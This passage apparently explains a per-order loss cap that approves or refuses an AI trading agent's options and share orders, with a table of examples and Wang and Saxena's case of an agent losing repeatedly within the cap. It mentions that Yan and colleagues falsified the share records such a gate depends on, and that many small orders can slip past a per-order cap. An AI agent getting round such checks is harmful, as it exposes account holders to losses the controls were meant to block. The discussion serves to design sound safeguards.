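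| Buy an option for $400 that will probably expire worthless | $400 | Approve |
| Buy 100 shares | $10,000 | Refuse |
| Sell a put and set aside the cash to buy the shares | $9,900 | Refuse |
| Sell a call on 100 shares that the account already owns | No limit for the order alone | Depends on whether the gate counts the shares |

The cap allows a purchase that will probably lose everything but blocks an ordinary investment in shares, because it doesn't account for how likely each result is. A broker could permit larger purchases by assuming that a share will fall by no more than, for example, 30%. But the limit would then depend on a current price and a guess about the future, and it would protect against losses only if both were right.

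Selling a call on shares already in the account is a common way to earn income. The payment slightly reduces what the owner can lose, so a gate that checks the whole account should allow the sale. To do so, the gate needs an accurate record of the shares, and Yan and colleagues falsified this kind of record.

The gate should also approve any order that reduces the account's worst-case loss, even if that loss is still above the cap. Otherwise an agent with a dangerous position could not close it in stages. Customers can place refused trades in person.

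The cap limits each loss but does not stop a misled agent from losing repeatedly. In another of Wang and Saxena's examples, an agent correctly predicts that a stock will rise and buys a 30-day call, but overpays because traders expect large price swings around an announcement. Once those expectations fade, the option loses money unless the stock has risen by more than 8.7%. The order passes the cap because the agent can lose only what it paid. Ten such purchases a day at $400 each could lose $4,000, which a daily cap of $1,000 would prevent even though each order is within its own cap.
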